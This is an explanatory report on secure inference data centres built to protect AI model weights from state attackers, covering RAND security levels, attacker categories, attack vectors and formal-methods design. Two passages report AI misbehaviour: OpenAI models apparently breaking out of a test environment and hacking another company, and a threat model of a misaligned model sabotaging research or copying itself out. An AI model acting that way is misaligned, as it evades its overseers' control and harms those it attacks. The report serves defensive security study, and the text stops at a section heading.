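# Secure inference data centres: protecting AI model weights from state attackers, and what outsiders can verify

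## What a secure inference data centre is

A secure inference data centre (SIDC) is a building where a valuable AI model answers users' questions. The model's weights, the learned numbers that turn a question into an answer, should never leave the building. The name comes from *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a strategy for protecting trained models against the most advanced state attackers, published in August 2026 by RAND, an American nonprofit research institute.

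Most AI data centres do several jobs. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, describes them as purpose-built for training, inference and applications. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer queries. An SIDC does only inference, and much of the design's promise depends on that restriction. Training requires engineers, changing software and wide access to the weights, whereas answering a query requires only a fixed program that reads the weights and returns text.

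### Weights, and why a stolen copy matters

A model's weights are stored as one or more files. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, described them in the talk *Security* as massive matrices that mostly sit in data centres full of high-performance AI chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, put frontier models, those at or beyond the most advanced of their time, in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. That much data is hard to copy out over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a portable drive.

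Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and research. Inference at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A thief who has the weights avoids the costs of training, data and research, but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

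The thief also escapes the owner's supervision. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts, and it can train the model to decline dangerous requests. These controls don't constrain someone who runs a private copy, and Thiergart pointed out that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training. The owner cannot call the copy back either, because the thief can duplicate it at almost no cost. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

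Model weights are easier to guard than an AI company's algorithmic secrets because they are large and few people need to read them directly, even when millions use the model. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and a valuable training method may be only "a couple lines of code", in Thiergart's words. RAND has since drawn up a separate framework for securing such algorithmic insights, with its own five security levels and 44 routes of attack.

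### Five levels, and what the highest one requires

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacks that the system should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | No number set |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | No number set |
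| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | Eight |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but SL5 makes the weaker claim that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few working on parts of SL4.

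Each level has a benchmark, a list of the measures RAND estimated were the minimum needed to reach it. RAND said the lists were meant for calibration and were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The SL5 benchmark includes every control from the lower levels and adds others, starting with where the weights are stored. RAND allowed two arrangements. In one, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the network, and the total leaving by all routes can't exceed 50 gigabytes a month. RAND expected training and much research to happen on such a network.

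For models in service, RAND expected a device modelled on the hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which certificate authorities keep the cryptographic keys that underpin secure websites. The module uses the keys without releasing them. RAND's variant would run the model, or fine-tune it within narrow limits, and its hardware would offer no way to read out the weights. RAND knew of no existing implementation and left many questions open, including how several devices would share the work of running a large model.

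Isolation does not stop every leak. An observer can work out data inside a machine from side channels, which are unintended physical signals such as the time a computation takes, the power it draws or the radio waves it gives off. If a chip finished sooner whenever certain weights were zero, someone who timed enough answers would learn something about those weights. The benchmark therefore requires running time to be independent of the weights' values, and requires the hardware on external connections to add noise and delays. RAND's experts disagreed about how well side-channel attacks work in practice, and this was one of the points on which they differed most.

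The benchmark also requires formal verification of the hardware components that the weights' secrecy depends on. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a design meets a written specification. Such a proof can cover every possible input to a circuit, whereas an engineer's tests cover only some. However, it does not protect against threats that the specification leaves out, or establish that the factory made the chip as designed.

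Proofs of this kind become impractical as a system grows, so designers try to shrink the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. On an ordinary server this includes the operating system, its drivers and the firmware, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. If a component outside the base fails or is compromised, the weights stay secret. The Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) cites a research design called Ascend-CC that removes the host computer's main processor from the base and leaves the AI chip to protect its own memory.

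Much of the rest of RAND's list concerns people and premises. Several armed guards protect the site at all times, and nobody, however trusted, works on the system alone. Staff inspect every device on the isolated network about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and planted bugs. They physically remove cameras, speakers, wireless parts and USB ports, because an intruder could switch them back on if they were only disabled in software. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection against threats and extortion. Overall security should match what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information, although RAND did not think government accreditation necessary.

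Some of the benchmark's measures would be painful for any business. If the password to an encrypted store is lost, so are the data, because the benchmark forbids any means of recovery. When a production system breaks, engineers may not connect an outside device to diagnose it, even if the service stays down. The organisation must write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as a national security agency. Hardware from outside needs continuous vetting and a recommendation from a similarly discriminating source. A dedicated team of top specialists looks for vulnerabilities that nobody has yet reported.

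RAND also calls for eight independent layers of security, and leaves the choice of layers to the security team. The team must believe that each layer would hold even if all the others had failed completely. Reviewers test each layer separately, and a breach of any one counts as a failure of the system's security. RAND set the number high because it expected the strongest states to come up with new vulnerabilities and unexpected methods quickly.

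### From "not possible" to "can be built today"

In 2024, RAND wrote of the top security level in its own benchmark, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It saw no feasible way to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. Serving a model was a particular gap. RAND assumed that customers would want the model online almost constantly, and it wrote that organisations would need more research and development before they could support models in production at SL5. However, it had excluded from the benchmark anything that depended on novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the remaining work was engineering.

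In April 2025, Perrigo's *TIME* article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study that had circulated inside the White House and that found the new American data centres exposed. A month later, Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at SL5 at all as an open research problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach SL5, and that on the default path those companies seem likely to automate AI research before they get there.

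In August 2026 RAND wrote that operators can build secure inference data centres today with proven technologies. This is consistent with its 2024 study, which addressed the harder problem of securing AI companies as a whole, including their training runs, research and public services. The 2026 claim covers only a single-purpose building with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) go as far as describing a service that runs intermittently and tolerates delay. A service that doesn't have to be constantly available can do without many of the connections that made the 2024 problem so hard.

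RAND conceded that the restrictions limit where such a facility would be useful. It recommended SIDCs for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments, which leaves out consumer chatbots and most commercial services. Its claim is also about the technology, not a finished building, and it urged interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping.

### A narrower thing than the SL5 network

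In the SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues apply RAND's label to something larger, an "SL5 Network" on which a company develops, trains and internally uses its models. The network has no connection to any external network, but it may join several sites, including remote offices, over encrypted links. Its innermost zones, called Weight Enclaves, contain the machines with direct access to the weights, and each enclave must fit within a single facility. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research into a model's inner workings all take place in these enclaves.

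The intended customer also differs. The draft's primary use case is an AI company close to fully automating its own research. The Task Force argues that at that point a model is worth more for speeding up work inside the company than for answering outsiders' questions. The company's engineers need to keep experimenting, so the Task Force has to find security measures that researchers can tolerate. It aims to give frontier companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. An SIDC, by contrast, receives a model after training has finished, so its designers can refuse nearly every request for flexibility.

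A single inference building may be feasible to secure even if a network of distant enclaves is not. Thiergart and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. A single inference building doesn't need links between enclaves, and vetting is easier if few people work on site. "SL5" refers to the attacker that a system should withstand, so the label can apply to both of these very different facilities, and a claim that SL5 is achievable is hard to assess without knowing which one the speaker means.

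### Being secure and being known to be secure

An SIDC's ability to protect its weights depends on its chips, walls, proofs and staff. Some of the measures that protect the weights also make it harder for a customer, a regulator or a rival state to know that the weights are secure. Under RAND's benchmark, operators at SL4 and above treat important details of their security system as sensitive, so they have good reason to withhold them from outsiders. A record without known thefts is weak evidence of security, because an undetected theft looks the same from outside as no theft. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Under the Task Force's draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility.

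## The attacker the design assumes

Security Level 5 is defined by the attacker a system should withstand, which RAND calls OC5. OC stands for operational capacity, a rough measure of the people, skill, time and money behind a single operation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five OC categories. They rank operations, not countries, so one intelligence agency may run many OC4 operations in a year but an OC5 operation only rarely.

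| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
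| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each row gives a rough upper limit. The 1,000 people in an OC5 operation include hackers, intelligence officers who recruit spies, and specialists in physical operations. They have legal cover from their government and can intercept communications. RAND thought the most capable states could run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

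A billion dollars is a lot to spend on one operation, given that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020. The billion dollars also excludes whatever the state already owns. A state that has found an unpublished flaw in a web browser can use it against many targets at little extra cost, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch is a poor guide to the cost of the next one.

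The *Threat Model* chapter of the SL5 Task Force's draft standard adopts RAND's figures and describes what this attacker would want. The targets include the most capable models, the research and software that could help a rival build comparable ones, and the models' inputs and outputs. An attacker could poison a model through its inputs or use its outputs to imitate it. States would have reason to acquire a model that automates AI research and to stop a rival from having one, so the attacker may attempt sabotage as well as theft. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, names China and Russia as states that may attempt either. An SIDC offers such an attacker fewer targets than an AI company's whole network because no research or training takes place in an SIDC.

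### How RAND assessed the threat

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its report's methodology chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, and six came from the security industry. The remaining six were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats.

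RAND used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors (methods that could bring someone closer to stealing the weights) in nine categories. It found public evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of these vectors. It also included some newer attacks that most of the experts who commented considered likely, and a few that several experts said states had used without leaving public evidence.

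The experts then helped RAND score each vector from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. RAND circulated draft scores, revised them and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Each published score is a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND disregarded an expert's claim that an attack was infeasible if that kind of attacker was known to have carried it out.

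A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%, with each score in between covering 20 percentage points. An operation succeeds if it helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security, and that if an attack was aimed at a particular defence, the company had that defence. The scores also reflect willingness, so an attack gets a lower score if a state could carry it out but would usually avoid it because of the cost or the risk of retaliation.

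The scores therefore don't estimate anyone's chance of stealing weights from an SIDC. RAND used them to decide which attacks each security level had to address, and it treated any score above 1 as feasible. Even a score of 1 is not negligible if an attacker can keep trying. With a 20% chance per attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 89% of the time.

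RAND's text says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. Its table contains nine that fit this description:

| Attack vector | OC4 score | OC5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors planted in security algorithms, protocols or products | 2 | 2 |
| Working out the weights from a model's answers | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Evading physical access controls | 3 | 5 |
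| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |
| Training an agent to get a job at the target | 3 | 5 |
| Financial or legal leverage over the organisation | 3 | 5 |

OC5 attackers receive the top score on 20 of the 38 vectors, compared with nine for OC4. The gap between the two is widest on six vectors, where it is two points. Four of these are in the table: evading access controls, armed break-ins, placed agents and leverage over the organisation. The other two are reaching a network with no outside connection and getting the organisation's leaders to approve access. Good software security does little against most of these, and an isolated building depends heavily on its physical security and its staff.

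### Nine categories, with cases

Four of RAND's categories cover familiar computer security problems. Attackers can run unauthorised code by exploiting software flaws, including zero-days, which are flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. Operation Triangulation used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. Attackers can also use someone's valid credentials. A group based in China got into the US Office of Personnel Management's systems with a login stolen from a subcontractor, in a breach that affected tens of millions of background-check records.

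A more ambitious attacker undermines the encryption or access control system itself. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products, which let them read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. Attackers can also bypass the main security system through a neglected route. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token gave wider permissions than intended. The exposed data was 19 times the size of a trillion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight.

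RAND's AI-specific category includes attacks on machine-learning software and attempts to copy a model by querying it. Researchers have extracted the embedding matrices, one component of the weights, from several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts' views on whether anyone could recover a whole model this way ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Distillation avoids the need to recover the weights by training an imitation on the model's answers. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

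Unexpected access to data and networks is the attack category that matters most for an isolated facility. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that had used USB devices over 15 years to reach air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It suspected that states were behind all of them. Operators also have to keep checking that an air-gapped network is still isolated. Those who run classified networks use automated tests to find accidental links to the internet, and one of RAND's experts said that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year.

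Gaining unauthorised physical access can be quite simple. Thieves trying to steal hundreds of millions of pounds from Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London office posed as overnight cleaners and planted keystroke recorders on its computers. Supply chain attacks reach the target through a company it trusts. The SolarWinds attackers compromised a software supplier and through it affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

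The ninth category is human intelligence. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and her recruiters used her opposition to US policy in Central America. RAND noted that recruiters can hide their identity and purpose. If an AI company employee wants AI progress to slow down, recruiters could propose a scheme that would supposedly slow it, and the employee would never learn which government was behind it.

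Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, combined several of these methods. It used at least four zero-days. According to press reports that RAND cites, its planners also attacked five vendors and set up front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the Natanz enrichment plant. This is probably the closest public precedent for an attack on an SIDC, although Stuxnet's code only had to get in and do damage, whereas a weight thief also has to get terabytes out.

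### How far the experts disagreed

RAND's scores don't show how widely experts disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed more about supply chains, physical access, spies and isolated networks than about ordinary digital attacks. Side channels and access to large numbers of zero-days were among the most disputed points. For the AI-specific attacks, most experts agreed only that nobody knew how feasible they were.

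The experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights, which a facility's designers must decide. Several insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts agreed more about insiders, whom they generally saw as a significant source of risk.

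If SL3 measures stop everyone, as one extreme position holds, much of an SIDC's extra cost is wasted. If nothing seriously hinders OC5, as the other holds, no building deserves the SL5 label. RAND looked for reasonable compromises where its experts disagreed. That is a sensible way to draw up a list of precautions, but a compromise between opposite beliefs is weak evidence of what would stop a state. Better evidence would have to come from what states have actually done, most of which is secret.

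### Why the public record understates state operations

The public record contains mainly operations that someone detected and disclosed. Most of the state attacks known to RAND's national security experts were never made public, so a count of public cases will be too low. It will also be skewed towards methods that defenders can detect.

Some past state capabilities were years ahead of public knowledge. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, by 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it then. Academic researchers published it only in the late 1980s. US officials learned during the Second World War that equipment leaks readable signals, but the first unclassified paper on the subject appeared in 1985. A backdoor in TETRA, a radio encryption standard used by police forces, existed from 1995 and became public in 2023. In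 an earlier RAND study, the median time between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and an outsider detecting it was five years.

States also steal these capabilities from one another. A Chinese group acquired an NSA exploit at least four years before anyone publicly reported it. Chinese law requires people who find flaws to report them to the state before they tell the vendor, so RAND expected the government to learn of most zero-days reported from China before a fix exists.

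Secrecy makes it hard to set either an upper or a lower limit on what the attacker can do. Someone who has seen classified operations may be right that a certain attack works, but a designer who can't see the evidence can't check how often it works or against which defences. RAND could say that its scores might be too low, but it had no public data to show by how much.

Much weaker attackers have also stolen data from AI companies. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks, which supplies AI tools and infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. In the first, attackers stole account information and access credentials. Fireworks attributed this intrusion to a well-known criminal group seeking money. In the second, attackers went through a supplier, the cloud provider that hosted the company's development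 machines, and took datasets and other AI-related data. Both look like OC3 operations on RAND's scale. They provide little evidence about what states have tried, but they show that an attacker doesn't need a billion dollars to steal valuable data from an AI business.

### Attackers with AI

RAND scored the attack vectors in 2024 and marked seven as likely to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific attacks, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and password cracking. RAND expected deceptive emails tailored to individual targets to be among the first attacks AI would improve.

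By 2026, AI systems could carry out intrusions themselves. OpenAI said its systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also among those who signed an open letter about the growing threat of AI-enabled attacks on US infrastructure (CBS News, *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

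This weakens the link between headcount and capability that RAND's categories depend on. If AI systems do work that once needed 100 specialists, a much smaller group might mount something like an OC4 operation. Automated discovery of software flaws would matter especially. RAND argued that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different problem from defending against one with two, because the first can defeat monitoring software and several layers of defence in turn. RAND gave OC3 attackers only a 2 for access to zero-days at scale, which is now probably too low.

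An SIDC's designers must already assume an attacker with plenty of zero-days, since OC5 scores 5 on every vector in that category. For them, AI mainly increases the number of attackers who might reach that level and how often each can try. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix flaws before the building opens, which is easier if the facility runs a small, fixed set of software.

### What the threat model leaves out

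Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. The facility's own government has simpler options. RAND warned that organisations would have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. A government can also use the law to order the operator to give it access, and eight layers of defence do not help if the operator has to obey.

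For a facility abroad, the host government has similar powers. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that local law may compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, even in an allied country. For an SIDC in the United States, a foreign customer or a rival state would have to count American authorities among the possible attackers, though their access might not worry an American national security customer.

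RAND's list also treats military force only as a means of theft. Its one military vector is the seizure of a facility, which scores just 2 for OC5 because it would be enormously costly and would probably provoke retaliation. But a state that wants to deprive its rival of a model can damage the data centre without seizing it. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. An adversary could target an SIDC built for national security for the same reason.

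The drones hit the two Emirati sites directly, and a nearby strike affected the Bahrain site. The attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that another disruption in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

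AWS said in September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati availability zones. These zones are groups of data centres meant to fail independently, but in Bahrain the damage affected several of them and exceeded what the company's redundancy could withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground sites, jamming and air defences as possible protection, but considers them costly and perhaps unreliable against sustained swarms of cheap drones.

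A drone strike could stop the service without giving the attacker a copy of the weights, and the owner may have another copy at the site where the model was trained. RAND's 2024 study excluded availability from its scope, and RAND's 2026 summary of the SIDC design says it will provide confidentiality and integrity but does not mention availability. The draft SL5 standard includes all three among its objectives. RAND's omission matters because it recommends SIDCs for national security and emergency response, whose users may need the model most when the building is under attack. A second facility would help, but it would also give thieves another copy to try to steal.

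The model itself may also act against its operator. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* describes a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. The Task Force expects defences against states to cover much of this risk, and leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later revisions. OpenAI's incident makes the risk seem less hypothetical, although O'Brien's report concerns a test environment, not a facility built to contain a model. A model inside an SIDC already runs on the machines that hold its weights and writes the answers that leave the building, whereas a human spy would still have to reach the weights.

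## How the facility is designed, from goals down to circuits

RAND proposes a "vertically integrated" strategy for designing an SIDC, in which one set of security goals governs every layer, from the facility's purpose and staffing down to its software and circuits. Under this "concept-to-circuit" methodology, the designers first decide what the building is for and what must never happen in it, then choose or build each part to fit, favouring minimal features made for the purpose. By contrast, engineers usually secure a data centre by buying general-purpose servers and then adding controls such as firewalls, access rules and monitoring software.

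Remote maintenance shows how the approaches differ. A typical server contains a small second computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine over a separate management network. IAPS lists management networks among the routes an attacker could use to send weights out of a data centre. An engineer who adds controls would put passwords, a firewall and monitoring on the management network, each of which may have its own flaws. A designer who starts from the goals would ask whether the facility needs remote maintenance at all and, if it doesn't, order boards without the second computer.

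Others also doubt that ordinary data centres are a good starting point. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks for assumptions in widely used standards that don't hold for AI, although it focuses on data centres for training. SecurityWeek concluded more bluntly from an analysis by Lava Labs that companies cannot use their existing data centre model as a blueprint for AI.

The SL5 Task Force took a more conventional approach. Its draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a standard catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what an organisation must add or change. They chose the catalogue partly because organisations that already use it could adopt the additions easily. That compatibility is useful to an AI company with an existing network and established practices, but less useful to the designers of an SIDC, which has no existing network. The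 two approaches overlap in places. For example, the Task Force also wants the machines that hold weights to run only the software they need.

### Starting from losses

Comer and Young, a RAND researcher and a consultant, described their design process in March 2026. They adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use to find out how a system could cause harm. Leveson wrote in *STPA Primer* (2013) that STPA, like other hazard analyses, aims to identify the scenarios that lead to losses, but has a "very different theoretical basis". Older methods mostly look for components that might break, whereas STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it also covers accidents in which all the components work as intended but interact badly.

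Thomas (2020), who teaches STPA at MIT, divides it into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model who or what controls each process, identify the commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each unsafe command could come about. A loss is the harm. VTT, a Finnish research institute, defines a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to a loss and that the designers can eliminate or control. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* uses the example of a chemical reactor, where deaths from toxic exposure are a loss and the release of the toxic chemical is the hazard. The release fits the definition of a hazard because the plant's engineers can prevent it, even though they can't control who is downwind.

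The same reasoning applies to theft. Suppose the loss is that a rival state obtains the weights, and one hazard is that a drive holding readable weights leaves the building. A technician who returns a failed drive to its manufacturer under warranty creates this hazard, even if the technician followed procedure and no security software failed. An analyst would ask when the command "release this drive" is unsafe. It is unsafe if nobody has erased the drive, or if the erasure failed without warning. The analyst might then set a constraint that no drive leaves the building intact. The designers could also remove the release step by having staff shred failed drives on site.

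Comer and Young began with the steps of the process and a generic architecture. They then aggressively pruned unnecessary steps and features, defined how each controller should behave and what constraints it must obey, and repeated the cycle in more detail. A controller here is any person, program or device that gives commands to something else. Pruning before writing constraints saves work, because a removed step needs no rules, monitoring or proof.

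They also used an intent specification, Leveson's format for recording a system in levels and linking each design decision to the reason for it. The top three levels let them treat the data centre as a "factory" and make choices before committing to an architecture. Treating it as a factory meant asking what comes in, what goes out and who has to be on the floor, which brought guards, deliveries and waste into the analysis alongside software. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard manual for STPA, has chapters on applying the method to whole organisations.

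Comer and Young call this approach strategy. They contrast it with tactics, in which engineers start from a list of threats, pick technical controls and assess a design after it is made. Strategy has an advantage against an OC5 attacker, whose methods may be years ahead of public knowledge. For example, designers can forbid intact drives from leaving the facility without knowing how a spy would try to remove one. They still need a threat model to decide how strong each barrier must be, and the analysis will miss any loss that nobody named.

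The evidence for the method is thin so far. Comer and Young contrast two days with two months for executives to agree on a strategy and act on it, and they quote favourable comments from executives. These are the impressions of people close to one project, and they concern speed and clarity, not resistance to attack. The method also depends heavily on who applies it. Comer and Young found that accurate refinement was possible only with subject-matter experts, and that large departures from standard STPA needed a facilitator.

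### Five choices and their price

The process led to five main decisions. The most unusual for a computing service is to tolerate delays and run the facility intermittently. Operators can therefore shut it down for inspection, check answers before releasing them, and add delays that hide how long each computation took. Users lose live conversation and most uses of AI agents, which may call a model hundreds of times in one task. If each answer were delayed by a minute, an agent that needed 100 answers in sequence would wait an hour and forty minutes.

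The software is fixed, and Comer and Young specify "no networking". In the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study, notes that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines. A facility that only answers queries needs far less, and engineers can study a small program thoroughly if it stays the same. However, fixed software means that nobody can correct a flaw or add a feature quickly, and without networking the model cannot search the web or use outside tools. Queries still have to enter and answers have to leave, so "no networking" cannot mean total isolation. RAND's August summary refers to "limited connectivity" and to data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction.

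Custom equipment lets designers leave out features that an attacker could use and keep the critical parts simple enough to prove correct. An attacker also can't buy an identical unit and practise on it. But custom equipment costs more, takes longer to make, and lacks the testing that a popular product gets from thousands of users and independent researchers. It is also hard to reconcile with RAND's claim that operators can build an SIDC today with proven technologies, because Thiergart and colleagues expect new security features in AI chips to take years to develop. Custom equipment is easiest to reconcile with RAND's claim if the custom parts are small devices that guard the boundaries and the AI chips behind them are commercial products.

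Restricting what can be physically brought into the facility gives attackers fewer chances to smuggle in a planted device, as Stuxnet's planners reportedly did with a mechanic's USB drive. But operators then have to buy most spare parts before the building opens, or inspect each later delivery at length. A new model's weights have to come in through the same controls, so customers would probably get new models less often than users of a public service.

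Keeping few people on site gives a foreign intelligence service fewer people to recruit, but it also slows repairs and leaves fewer people to notice something odd. Security requirements limit how far the operator can cut staff. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present in the protected zones, and under RAND's 2024 benchmark, staff inspect every device on the isolated network about once a week. In a building with thousands of machines, those inspections alone would need a sizeable team, unless designers sealed the machines in larger units that staff could check together.

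The five choices depend on one another. Fixed software needs fewer engineers on site, and a small staff is acceptable only if the service can stop while it waits for repairs. If a customer insisted on round-the-clock service, the facility would again need spare parts, technicians and probably remote diagnosis. So an operator can't relax one restriction for a customer's convenience and assume the rest of the security case still holds.

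### What a proof covers

RAND reserves formal methods for high-assurance components and for the protocols that pass data between the facility's isolated zones. For example, a small device might be meant to forward a 64-byte message only if it has an approved format. There are 2⁵¹² possible messages, a number with 155 digits, so no test could try them all. A formal proof can establish that the device rejects every message in the wrong format.

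Not every part needs this much assurance. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, a set of Pentagon slides, proposes five levels that a contractor could climb one at a time:

| Level | What the contractor delivers |
|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's architecture |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate that the software cannot corrupt or leak memory |
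| 4 | Models of the system and proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Full specifications of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats |

An SIDC's boundary devices would need the top level. A lower level might be enough for a program that controls the cooling, provided the design isolates that program from the weights.

Even a correct proof can leave a system open to attack if the specification is incomplete. Researchers had proved security properties of the handshake in WPA2, the exchange that sets up encryption keys on most Wi-Fi networks. In 2017 others showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it had already used, which weakened the encryption and exposed traffic. The proofs were sound, but the properties they covered did not include a requirement that each key be installed only once. In September 2025 researchers held a seminar at Dagstuhl, a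 German computer science centre, on how to write good specifications and keep them up to date.

Physical effects can cause failures that a proof about a program doesn't rule out. In some memory chips, reading one row very rapidly can flip bits in the rows beside it, an effect known as Rowhammer. Such proofs normally assume that memory keeps whatever the program wrote there, so Rowhammer can make a program fail even when every step of its proof is valid. Most proofs also leave out power use and radio emissions, so designers have to deal with these through shielding, measurement and careful circuit design.

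Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could move data out by chaining together individually authorised operations on an AI chip. One remedy they suggest is to restrict the chip to a few larger programs that engineers have verified both separately and in combination. That avoids waiting for chip makers to add new protections, but it may make the software harder to build. This would probably be less of a problem for a fixed inference service than for a research network, because the inference service runs the same few programs all day.

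The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* observes that people always have to trust something, such as the specification, the proof checker, the hardware or the physical environment. Formal verification leaves them with far fewer things to trust. It can also expose mistakes before a product ships. For example, it helped researchers discover that an attacker could impersonate a client under a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic.

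### What proofs cost, and how AI could change the price

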